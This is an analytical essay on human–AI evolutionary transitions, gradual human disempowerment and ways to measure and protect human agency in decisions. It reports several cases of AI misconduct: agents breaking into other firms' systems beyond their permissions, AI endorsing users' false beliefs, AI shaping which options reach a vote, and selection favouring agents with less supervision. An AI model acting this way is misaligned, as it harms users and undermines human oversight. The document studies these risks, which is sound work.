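Animals, plants and fungi are made of complex cells, which have a nucleus and other internal compartments. These cells descend from a partnership between two microbes, a bacterium and an archaeon (a member of another ancient group of single-celled organisms). The bacterium came to live inside the archaeon, and its descendants became mitochondria, the compartments that supply the cell with usable energy. They lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the nucleus. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, far too few to live independently, and most human cells would soon die without their mitochondria.

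Richards, Eme and Archibald (2024) call the origin of complex cells one of the most difficult problems in biology. Anyone who uses it as a guide to the future is therefore relying on an event that nobody fully understands.

When separate evolutionary units combine into one, biologists call it a major evolutionary transition. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and some solitary insects evolved to live in colonies. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, distinguishes "fraternal" transitions, in which relatives stay together, from "egalitarian" ones, in which unrelated partners join. The origin of animals was fraternal, since an animal's cells all descend from one fertilised egg. A merger of people and AI would be egalitarian because the partners have separate origins, but they would not necessarily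 be equals afterwards.

### What makes something an evolutionary individual

An evolutionary individual is a unit that selection can act on as a whole. Such units must differ in ways that affect how many offspring they leave, they must reproduce, and their offspring must resemble them. Honeybee colonies meet all three conditions. They differ in this way, they produce new colonies, and a new colony resembles the old one because its members descend from the same queen.

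These conditions are hard to meet. Reproducing as a group is complicated, and selection among groups can't explain how it began, because such selection requires groups that already reproduce. Rainey proposes that the surroundings can supply group reproduction at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond where microbes need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes so heavy that it sinks. A cell from a surviving mat then drifts over and starts a new mat on the empty reed. The mats now differ, reproduce and pass on their traits, although no cell has evolved any ability to form a group.

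Rainey also reports an experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of red and green bacteria that were otherwise identical, so each well looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the wells and used each remaining well to start two new ones, with about 100 cells in each. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but the mixture lasted when they kept the yellowest wells.

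Selection among groups can therefore outweigh competition within them. But the experimenters did all the discarding and refilling. Rainey expects, based on mathematical models, that such cells would eventually evolve interactions that keep the mixture stable without outside help, though the experiment did not show this.

### A person with an assistant

People with AI assistants vary, and an assistant can affect whether its user has children, such as by influencing whom she meets. But a baby isn't born with a copy of her mother's assistant, so the pair as a whole has no inheritance. Rainey thinks a law could supply it by requiring every person to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their child's. The pair of human and device would then have offspring that resembled it, without any change to the human genome. He points out that parents already hand down phones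 with their apps, and in 2023 he called transitions of this kind "imminently realizable".

An invented example shows why it matters whether children inherit copies of their mothers' assistants. Half of all mothers use assistant A and have 2.2 children on average, while the other half use assistant B and have 2.0. If every child gets a copy of her mother's assistant, A's share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation and to about 72 per cent after ten. If children instead use whatever is on sale when they grow up, the extra children make no difference to A's share. Some assistants may still affect how many children people have, but the effect can't build up through selection over generations of human–AI pairs.

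Rainey considers the objection that people have always had tools. A hammer can help its owner survive, and hammers improve over time as people copy the better designs. He replies that AI learns from its user and responds at once, so the two could become dependent on each other far more quickly. This is a good reason to expect a faster process, but his argument depends mostly on the rule of inheritance, which could also apply to hammers if a law required parents to hand them down.

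### A firm with agents

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, suggests that firms may be closer to the threshold. Firms differ and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. AI could change this if a firm's routines, training and ways of making decisions became part of a system that someone could copy. A partner in a dental practice might leave with a copy of the AI that runs it, hire new staff and soon have a practice much like the old one. If some practices regularly produced more such offspring than others because of features they passed on, selection would act on combinations of people and AI.

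Franchises already copy a business in a similar way, using a manual. But a thousand identical restaurants might still be one large firm, much as a strawberry plant with many runners can be one plant. Franchising would be more like reproduction if the new business could compete with its parent and survive the parent's bankruptcy. AI might copy a firm more faithfully than a manual can, because a manager has to interpret the manual correctly.

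### A society

Some writers apply the theory to whole societies, with or without AI. Carmel argues in *Human societal development* that human society may be becoming a new level of individual above the person. He traces six steps, from the first farming settlements through cities, kingdoms and empires to a possible global network. People have become more specialised along the way, and few could now feed and clothe themselves alone.

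Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, replies that a society doesn't reproduce just because people depend on it. He relies on a distinction Daniel McShea uses between three kinds of selection, in which a unit succeeds by lasting longer than its rivals, growing larger, or leaving more offspring. A clone of aspen trees that spreads across a hillside, for example, succeeds by growing. McShea thinks only the third kind produces the complex adaptations of a true individual, and societies rarely have daughter societies. An empire that conquers its neighbours is growing rather than reproducing, as is a country that attracts migrants. Kim Sterelny, whom Nejad Kourki also cites, remarks that a large tree is not fitter just because it has more cells.

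Rainey largely agrees. He compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain, which is competition between populations and doesn't make either population an individual. McShea admits that his judgement is impressionistic, because nobody has measured how often societies reproduce, grow and survive in a way that would allow comparison with organisms. Still, giving a government a powerful AI system wouldn't give the country any more offspring, though it might make the country better coordinated or help it last longer.

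### One AI for the whole world

Two years after his first paper, Rainey returned to the subject with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they argue that people and AI could come to function as one individual as the two grow more dependent on each other. They imagine an AI that spans the globe and doesn't replicate. It advises people, mediates between them, learns from them and in turn shapes what they do. A press release about the paper, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), describes a possible division of labour in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre for information.

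The release lists three early signs. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI systems that then affect their behaviour. People also rely on AI for memory and decisions, so they may find it increasingly hard to do without. These are all good evidence of a feedback loop, and some are evidence of dependence, but none involves a combination of people and AI that has offspring.

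A single worldwide system would also have no rivals. Selection between systems requires a population of them, and a lone system could only last or grow. In a blog post, Bownds (2025) reads the paper as suggesting that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI. That would provide several competitors, but Nejad Kourki's objection would still apply if they mostly spread without reproducing.

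### Three routes to a composite

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* addresses part of this problem by distinguishing three ways AI could enter human evolution. "Autogenic" means that the new part comes from within. People made AI, whereas the mitochondrion's ancestor was an independent organism before it joined its host. Rainey asks whether something a lineage has produced could later become part of a new individual.

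Biology offers some partial precedents. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the copy can take on a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. Language also came from people and changed how they lived without creating a new individual. In dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, cancer cells have escaped the animal they arose in and now spread between animals, evolving as separate lineages that harm their hosts. In experiments with microbes, cell lines that at first exploited a group have ended up helping it reproduce. Nobody has yet found a clear case of a tool making the same transition.

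In Rainey's first route, AI lasts and improves without having descendants. Companies retrain a model and keep what works, so changes accumulate in an updated system rather than in a population of offspring. This describes today's language models fairly well. Such a system can alter selection on people by changing which human traits lead to more children. But it doesn't make humans and AI reproduce as a unit, and Rainey places this route largely outside full individuality. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

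The second route requires AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve. People could then form partnerships with them, as once-independent microbes did with each other, and the partners might come to reproduce together. They might also conflict and need ways to punish or avoid partners that cheat. In a viewpoint for *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) warned that self-replicating AI could spread rapidly beyond human control. This route therefore includes a long and dangerous stage in which nothing guarantees that AI will depend on people. Lo and Zhao's model, in which AI's dependence on humans was not enough to make it treat them well, applies directly to that stage.

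In the third route, children inherit AI from their parents, as under a law Rainey imagined in 2023. He considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Human–AI pairs would descend from other pairs, as they would if humans partnered with self-replicating AI, so selection could build adaptations that belong to the pair as a whole.

The 2026 paper therefore mostly rules out humans forming a new evolutionary individual with the kind of non-replicating AI that he and Hochberg had imagined. This correction is sensible. It also means that the two routes to a new individual depend on AI lineages that evolve by themselves and a reliable system for passing AI from parent to child, neither of which exists yet.

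### Symbiogenesis at the Santa Fe Institute

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, among others, approaches the question through symbiogenesis, the merging of organisms. The argument starts from the idea that some of evolution's largest steps came from such mergers. On this view, AI systems share important qualities with living things, including energy use, learning and agency, so a theory about mergers between organisms might also cover a merger between people and machines. The argument fits well with his claim, made with Evans and Bratton, that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds.

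He helped to organise the Santa Fe Institute's working group on this hypothesis, which met on 17 and 18 September 2026. Biologists, philosophers, computer scientists, social scientists and a historian of science fiction discussed subjects such as artificial life and superorganisms. They plan a position paper, and some members are seeking money to study "centaur" systems that combine human and machine intelligence. Evans came away thinking the approach could refresh "increasingly stale" ideas about regulating AI. Google, which employs two of the four organisers and partly funded the meeting, has an obvious interest in how regulators think about AI, because AI would be harder to restrict if they saw it as part of ourselves rather than as a product.

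The list of shared qualities leaves out those that matter most for a transition, such as reproducing together. A guide dog uses energy, learns and acts, and its owner may depend on it completely, but the two don't reproduce together. The institute's account also gives the origin of multicellular life as an example of symbiogenesis, alongside the complex cell. In Rainey's terms, that was a fraternal transition, one between relatives, so it does little to explain how two very different partners come to share their fate.

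When Evans speaks of AI becoming part of us, he could also mean cognitive integration rather than an evolutionary merger. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) separates whether a person and an AI system reproduce as a unit from whether they think as one. Either could happen without the other. A childless woman might share a mind with her AI assistant, and a family might hand down its AI assistants for centuries while everyone still did their own thinking.

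Shi describes five levels of integration between a person and an AI system. At the lowest level, the system is a tool that the user can put down without changing how she thinks. The middle levels are aids such as navigation apps, habits that the person and system develop together, and shared records that shape what both do next. At the highest level, the system takes part in her thinking. To show this, researchers would need evidence that influence runs both ways and lasts. Suppose a woman uses her memory of a holiday to correct her assistant's account of it, and the stored account later changes what she remembers. If that shared memory also affected her plans and feelings, and she could still correct it, she and the assistant would be maintaining it together. Shi says that nobody has established this for any current system.

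### Which partner would be the mitochondrion?

In the comparison with the complex cell, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* says humans could be the mitochondrion. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy under the nucleus's control. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition ends up in control. Once selection acts on the combination, it makes no difference that people invented AI. The part best placed to coordinate information and reproduction may take over, and humans could end up in an "essential but subordinate role".

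But which partner resembles the mitochondrion depends on the feature being compared. Humanity does if the feature is supplying energy, since people build the power stations. AI does at present if the feature is being unable to survive alone, because people managed without AI until recently and no AI system could keep its own data centre running for long. The archaeon took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, and people are taking AI into their homes and offices, which would again make AI the mitochondrion. Rainey and Hochberg's division of labour doesn't match either half of the cell, because it gives humans both energy and reproduction, whereas in a real cell the mitochondria supply energy and the nucleus holds most of the genes.

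The cell's history shows that a merger can leave one partner with almost no independence. To judge whether humans or AI would be that partner, we would need to know which functions people had handed over and whether they could take them back.

### A gain for the whole

Biologists usually measure the success of an evolutionary individual by its descendants, which doesn't show whether its parts are better off. In the experiment with red and green bacteria, the yellow wells succeeded because the faster-growing green cells could not take over, which was bad for the green cells. Mitochondria are a more complicated case because they are vastly more numerous than they could have been if their ancestor had stayed a rare free-living bacterium, yet they have lost nearly everything that made it independent.

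People could likewise become more numerous, healthier and less able to decide anything important. Rainey comes close to saying this with the example of the firm. If competition favoured businesses that copied themselves reliably, those businesses would tend to keep employees who complied with the AI's routines. The firm's lineage might flourish even if its employees disliked the work and had no say in it.

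Hochberg takes a calmer view. In the Max Planck release, he calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions produced more complex and stable organisms, though the parts lost some autonomy. That is true of the organisms, but cells, unlike people, have no plans that a loss of autonomy could frustrate. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg find it hard to predict whether a transition would be adaptive. They want people to steer towards integration while keeping human agency. These aims may conflict, since Rainey argues in a later paper that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition.

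Carmel predicts that societies will increasingly control their members as they become more integrated. Nejad Kourki answers with the work of David Graeber and David Wengrow, who describe early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine that managed complex urban life without much control from the top. These cities offer some hope that integration need not bring more control. The reply works because societies are not organisms. If people and AI did form a true evolutionary individual, the cities would be a much weaker precedent.

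### Selection on pairs or on products

At present, companies decide which models to copy and which to retire based on sales, costs and test results, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, not on how many children a model's users have. Selection therefore acts on the products. People choose among these products and are affected by them, so the two can keep changing each other without forming a single unit.

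Defenders can fairly reply that AI doesn't have to copy itself to be part of an individual, since a mitochondrion also depends on machinery that the nucleus controls. What matters is whether the copies pass from parent to offspring. Rainey makes this point about the microbes that live in and on the human body. If a baby received all her microbes from her mother, the microbes and their hosts would evolve together as units. But people also pick up microbes from other people and their surroundings, which weakens the link.

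A software update weakens it in the same way, but much more. A human generation is roughly 25 years, so a company that replaced its model every year would do so 25 times per generation. Each time, every family would receive the same new model, regardless of which assistant had served its ancestors best. In the example of assistants A and B, natural selection took ten generations to raise A's share to 72 per cent. The company that makes B could quickly undo this by buying A and switching it off.

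A family's data might last longer than any model. If parents passed a store of messages, habits and preferences to their children, and each new model learned from it, the store could be inherited even though the model wasn't. The defenders' case is strongest here, but whoever could edit or delete the store would have power over what the family passed on. Rainey also worries that governments or religious groups could insert algorithms that favour their own aims, and he doubts the inherited information could ever be free of outside influence.

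### What would count as evidence

Defenders mainly reply to all these objections that they are describing the conditions for a transition, not predicting one. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says that Rainey's latest paper doesn't predict a transition. The paper calls its own analysis speculative, which is much more cautious than "imminently realizable". Rainey also argues that people could easily miss a transition because AI began as a tool and would still look like one. The first stages of the complex cell may also have looked unremarkable, so the absence of a human–AI individual today doesn't show that none could develop.

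This is reasonable as long as the conditions are strict enough that they might not be met. Heavy use of AI and distress when it stops working shouldn't count as evidence, since people can depend on electricity without forming a new organism with the grid. For families, researchers would need to find that children's assistants resembled their own parents' assistants more than they resembled the assistants of other families using the same product. They would also need to show that the inherited differences affected how many children people had, and separate this effect from those of genes, money and upbringing. One way to separate them would be to study children who had received a copy of an assistant from someone other than a parent.

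Firms would be quicker to study, because new ones appear every year. An investigator could follow businesses that start with a copy of another firm's AI and see whether they resemble that parent firm more than competitors of the same size in the same trade. If the resemblance lasted over several generations, and firms with certain inherited routines left more descendants, selection on the combination of people and AI would have begun. It would be stronger evidence if routines spread because they helped the firm reproduce, even though they made its staff or its AI worse at something else. The strongest evidence would be that neither the people nor the AI could any longer start a new firm without the other. An AI that could hire a new workforce whenever the old one left would not meet that test, however much the workers needed it.

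## Can people lose control while co-evolution continues?

People could lose most of their influence over AI without merging with it. Critics of the co-evolutionary framing object that two parties can keep changing each other while one party's share of the influence shrinks. Suppose people make 90 of every 100 important decisions in a company and AI systems make the other ten. Each year, the AI takes over a tenth of the decisions people still make. After ten years people make about 31 of the 100, and after thirty years about four. People and AI are still co-evolving throughout, because the AI's decisions affect what the staff do next, and what the staff do affects how the company retrains the AI.

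One partner in co-evolution can lose most of its independence while still influencing the other. Mitochondria, for example, have lost nearly all of theirs but still influence the cells that contain them. Even if people never controlled technology, as Lee claims, they can still lose the influence they have, so the claim does not answer the critics.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) use the term gradual disempowerment for the danger that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI takes over the work that made them necessary. Jedlička (2026) points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* that AI systems seize control quickly in conventional accounts of AI catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning a takeover. Each company or ministry hands over a task because AI does it better or more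 cheaply, and the danger comes from the combined effect of these decisions.

The argument depends on why institutions serve people. One reason is that people can vote out a government or stop buying a product. Another is that institutions need people in order to run. A car maker has to offer wages that attract workers and build cars that people want to drive. If AI systems do the work, the company needs fewer workers. If it sells mostly to other automated companies, it also has less reason to build what people want.

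Culture has depended on people in a similar way, since for most of history only people could pass it on. If a belief ruined everyone who held it, eventually no one would be left to spread it. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas without living by them, so a harmful idea could spread much further before it died out.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but automated weapons would fire unless someone had designed them not to. In Jedlička's summary, the process ends in an AI-run state that is effective but gives citizens no way to take part.

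When people lose influence over the economy, the state or public opinion, they find it harder to keep influence over the other two. Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. As AI takes over jobs, that share falls to 10 per cent, and taxes on a few AI companies make up the difference. People who have lost their jobs ask the government to tax those companies more heavily and pay everyone an income, but the government now depends more on the companies than on them. The companies can also afford lobbyists, and voters who get their news through AI may come to see the change as inevitable. People would normally use the state to correct the economy and public opinion to correct the state, so they have few remedies left if their influence over all three weakens together.

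Dependence can't be the whole explanation, though. Governments pay pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote and partly because everyone else hopes to draw a pension later. Political scientists have long argued that oil revenue frees rulers from needing taxpayers, but Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and it stayed a democracy. Institutions that people set up while their work or taxes are needed may therefore last after that need ends. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians for nearly everything except revenue, so the example is only partly reassuring.

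Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive 60 per cent of the income in an economy of 100 units. If the economy grows to 2,000 units and their share falls to 6 per cent, they receive 120 units. Their income has doubled, but they are relatively disempowered because their spending now has little effect on what the economy produces. If their share instead falls to 1 per cent, they are absolutely disempowered because they receive 20 units, a third of what they started with. They may not be able to outbid AI companies for land and energy, and in the worst case could no longer get what they need to survive.

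People might happily accept the relative kind because they would be getting richer, but they would then have little power to prevent the absolute kind. Even if the absolute kind never happened, they could have lost something that money doesn't replace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a permanent loss of influence over civilisation's long-term direction as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive and prosper.

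### Selection among AI systems

The AI systems that take over this work may not be the ones people would have chosen. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. If these agents are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

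*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument using the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and unequal rates of spread. AI products can meet all three, since companies build new ones from old ones and drop those that don't sell.

The *Overview* calls AI systems "selfish" if they help people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand, because this reduces human control. The word describes that effect, not a motive. Suppose two companies sell agents that handle insurance claims. One agent asks a person to approve each large payment, and the other doesn't, which makes it 5 per cent cheaper to run. If insurers buy the cheaper agent, the one with less supervision spreads, even though nobody set out to reduce supervision.

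Lewontin's conditions show that selection will occur, but not which traits it will favour. Dogs are much tamer than wolves because people preferred tame ones, and customers could likewise prefer helpful AI. Lo and Zhao's model suggests that this might fail unless helpful systems receive a reward that selfish ones don't share. In the insurance example, the insurer saves money when a claim is wrongly rejected and the customer bears the cost, so the market rewards the wrong agent. A law that made insurers pay for such mistakes could reverse the advantage. Hendrycks proposes institutions that encourage cooperation, limits on what agents can do, and careful design of their motivations.

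### Counting who can decide

If the human share of influence can shrink unnoticed, people need a way to measure it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, proposes one that uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of participants who can settle a decision if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

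They suggest tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members can settle a question. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the members.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
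|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

After the first replacement, six of the ten possible three-member majorities include the AI, though the change looks harmless because people still hold four of the five seats. After the second, the three remaining people can decide without AI only if they all agree. After the third, the AI members can pass anything they agree on without the two remaining people, who can no longer pass anything by themselves. If all three AI members run on the same model, they may agree most of the time.

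Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions. If the five-person committee drops two members, two of the remaining three can decide. Every coalition is still human, but the minimal size falls from three to two and the number of minimal coalitions from ten to three. Another pathway is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. If the committee keeps all five people and adds two AI members, a majority needs four votes, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are all-human.

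The count also requires someone to define an AI vote. A committee member who is ill might send a program to vote for her. Her seat still counts as human if the program votes exactly as she instructs, but not if she tells it to use its own judgement, even though she is still officially the member.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition can settle every question. Boudreaux describes this in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) as AI systems being in control and people being unable to get their agency back. But whether people have lost control depends on who is in the coalition, not just on there being only one. A committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all its members, and few people would call it disempowered. The single coalition could also consist of a few people who own the AI systems. That would be a catastrophe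 for everyone else, but some humans would still be in control. This possibility is worth taking seriously because AI computing power is already highly concentrated. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent.

### The options that never reach a vote

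The third pathway is agenda control, in which the AI has no vote but influences which options people see. Counting voters can miss this completely. Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about the options the AI left out.

Suppose a committee of five has to decide whether to turn a town's empty school into a library, a clinic or flats. Two members rank the library first, then the clinic, then the flats. Two others prefer the clinic, then the flats, then the library. The fifth prefers the flats, then the library, then the clinic. If they vote on two options at a time, each option beats one alternative and loses to the other: the library beats the clinic by three to two, the clinic beats the flats by four to one, and the flats beat the library by three to two.

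Suppose an AI system assesses the three plans and sends the two it rates best to the committee. If it drops the flats, the library wins. If it drops the library, the clinic wins, and if it drops the clinic, the flats win. The system can therefore determine which of the three plans wins, even though all ten minimal coalitions remain entirely human. It doesn't need to deceive anyone or have an aim of its own, since a slightly wrong cost estimate could have the same effect.

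One way to deal with this is to count the shortlist as a decision too. The AI is a decisive coalition of one at that stage, so the loss of human influence becomes visible. But most real decisions have far more than three options, and somebody has to narrow them down. Human officials have done this for centuries, often with their own preferences in mind. A committee could ask to see a random sample of what the AI rejected, which would at least show whether it was discarding plans people would have wanted to discuss.

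People may also have too little time to use the votes they have. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) gives the invented example of a housing office clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She sees a one-line reason beside each name and can change any placement, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. Although she formally decides alone, in practice she will leave most of the ranking unchanged unless a mistake is obvious.

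Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have and how many kinds of decision an AI system covers. Trends in these figures would be useful, but the override rate is hard to interpret. If the clerk changes nothing all month, she may have given up checking, or the rankings may be good. Her changes could also make the list worse, as happened when people overruled an AI that was better than they were at spotting fake hotel reviews. An office could find out more by slipping a few deliberate mistakes into the list and seeing whether she catches them.

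### What happens in conversations with Claude

Committees and states may lose influence so slowly that measuring the loss will take decades of records, but there is already some evidence about individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined real-life use of the chatbot Claude for signs that conversations had disempowered users. They classified the conversations by whether they distorted a user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. The classification also covers circumstances that can make such distortions worse, which *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) lists as treating the AI as an authority, becoming attached to it and relying on it.

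In some conversations, users adopted false beliefs that the AI had endorsed and then acted on them. They filed documents, ended relationships, moved home or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret. Other users sent messages the AI had drafted to people they were close to, and later felt the messages were not really theirs. One wrote that they should have listened to "my own intuition".

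Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user's value judgements suffering in this way. They warn against taking this as reassurance, because their method detects harm only when a user acknowledges it in the same conversation. It would miss someone who regretted a message a week later. Someone whose values had shifted might never regret it, and the researchers compare this to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

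These cases are strong evidence that the harm occurs, but they can't show how common it is or how much of it Claude caused. A man who asks a chatbot whether his neighbours are plotting against him probably suspected them already, and a friend might have encouraged him too. To isolate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare people with similar suspicions who did and didn't discuss them with a chatbot.

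One person's regretted message also doesn't show that a society can't govern itself. Individual and collective agency can even move in opposite directions. Boudreaux says his own agency has grown with AI, since he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could. He tries to write down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

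Teaching might help more people form such habits. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* matches a set of lessons about AI to the distortions that Sharma and colleagues describe. But its author made this match after reading their paper, and knows of no direct evidence that people who understand how AI works are less inclined to treat it as a person.

### Agents that acted together

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted together outside the task they had permission for. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, this was one of a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents got out of control and broke into other companies' systems. The series increased concern about Europe's readiness.

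Such incidents are evidence about human control. A United Nations panel of 40 experts concluded in its first report that there is not yet a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI, according to dpa-AFX. A break-in gives people something to investigate and a reason to act, but gradual disempowerment might never produce such an event, because every system could be doing exactly what its owner asked. A society could therefore get much better at preventing break-ins and still hand over one decision after another to AI.

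### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička thinks the gradual scenarios underestimate how people would respond. He argues that they are too close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. The only feedback they include makes the danger worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without strikes, protest movements or political parties that want to stop it, which he finds implausible given how people have reacted to earlier technologies.

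Jedlička wants such scenarios to specify social mechanisms, the recurrent ways in which people and institutions change what a technology does. One is interpretation. If customers believe that their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if its finances were sound. People's reaction to AI will likewise depend on what they expect from it as well as on what it does. He therefore distinguishes a technological singularity, a threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that could happen because people expect that threshold. The result could be a slowdown, a violent conflict or a split between countries that take different paths.

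Opposition could halt the decline in human control if people's power to resist lasts as their other influence declines. Suppose the company hands a tenth of its staff's remaining decisions to AI each year, and the staff take back two. The number they make then stops falling at 20, because a tenth of 20 is also two. But if they can take back only half of the decisions that passed to the AI that year, the number falls by 5 per cent a year and still heads towards zero. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so gradual disempowerment would make strikes less effective.

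Jedlička is right that a forecast has to explain why opposition would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues explain this only in part. They give good reason to expect resistance to weaken over time, but not to expect that people will wait until it is too weak. Timing matters a lot because it is far easier for people to protect the jobs, votes and committee seats they still have than to win them back after losing them.

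*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to give a more detailed mechanism. In the future it imagines, advanced AI systems allocate public resources according to what attracts the most attention. Careful human deliberation then looks slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more. People lose practice at making decisions and become less able to challenge AI's decisions, and eventually the arrangement becomes permanent. This explains how each step could lead to the next, but it doesn't answer Jedlička, because every step still pushes in the same direction. The last steps are also too strong, because people who are out of practice will find it harder to contest a decision, but it doesn't follow that they can't.

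There has already been some resistance. In autumn 2026, Finland and Estonia called for an EU-level response to serious AI incidents, and Hungary proposed national contact points for cases in which a company loses control of a model. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in November. The companies agreed to some independent testing and to shutting down systems that go wrong. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. These measures also mainly address systems that misbehave, and it will be much harder to mobilise people against systems that do what their buyers want.

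### Mutual change without mutual benefit

Gradual disempowerment is itself a co-evolutionary account. Institutions adopt AI, people adapt to the changed institutions, and both then create demand for more AI. Defenders of the co-evolution framing can therefore reply that the critics have described a bad form of co-evolution, not an alternative to it. On this view, writers who generalize from flowers and pollinators are wrong to assume that co-evolution benefits both sides.

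The reply is correct, but if "co-evolution" covers both a thriving partnership and the end of human influence, the fact that people and AI are co-evolving is not reassuring by itself. Anyone who offers it as reassurance also has to say who gains, who can refuse and whether people could leave the arrangement.

### AI institutions that check one another

Evans and colleagues also suggest a way to govern the society of people and agents they hope for. They think the usual method of training AI through human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child and can't work for billions of agents. Instead, they propose "institutional alignment", in which agents have to fill defined roles, much as a court works because everyone knows what a judge and a jury are supposed to do. Governments would use AI systems to check those of companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's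 AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether the executive's risk assessments comply with the constitution.

There is a good practical argument for using AI in oversight. A regulator whose staff work with spreadsheets has little chance of catching automated trading systems that collude. Refusing to use AI in oversight could therefore leave people with less control than using it would.

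However, these checks depend on the systems making different mistakes. Suppose an auditing program misses one unfair rejection in ten. If a second program also misses one in ten, and its mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both run on the same model and miss the same cases, one in ten still gets through. Governments would need to buy auditing programs from different developers and test whether they fail in different ways. That may be difficult when so few companies make the leading models.

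A more basic problem is that AI systems can keep each other in check without any of them being answerable to people. The offices of an automated government could have the right amount of power over each other while no citizen belonged to any decisive coalition. Evans and colleagues insist that humans remain in the loop, and they appeal to the founders of the United States, who wanted power to check power. But the *Federalist* essay they cite, from 1788, calls dependence on the people the "primary control" on government and treats checks between its branches as "auxiliary precautions". If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI threatens the government's dependence on the people, and checks between AI systems can't replace it.

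### Minimum numbers of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes settings such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Some forms of this rule are much weaker than they look. If the committee of five must include at least three people, the two AI members and one person can still outvote the other two people. If every majority must include at least one human vote, one compliant person is enough to satisfy the rule.

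A stronger version would require a majority of the whole committee and also a majority of its human members. With two people and three AI systems, nothing could then pass unless both people agreed, but they would still need at least one AI vote to pass anything. Because the people could block decisions but not make them alone, this rule would preserve a good deal of human control but much less human agency.

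None of these rules prevents an AI system from choosing the options, so a rule that sets a minimum number of human voters must also give people some say over the shortlist. The rule must also apply to a whole industry. If only one insurer keeps people on its claims committee, it may charge more and lose customers.

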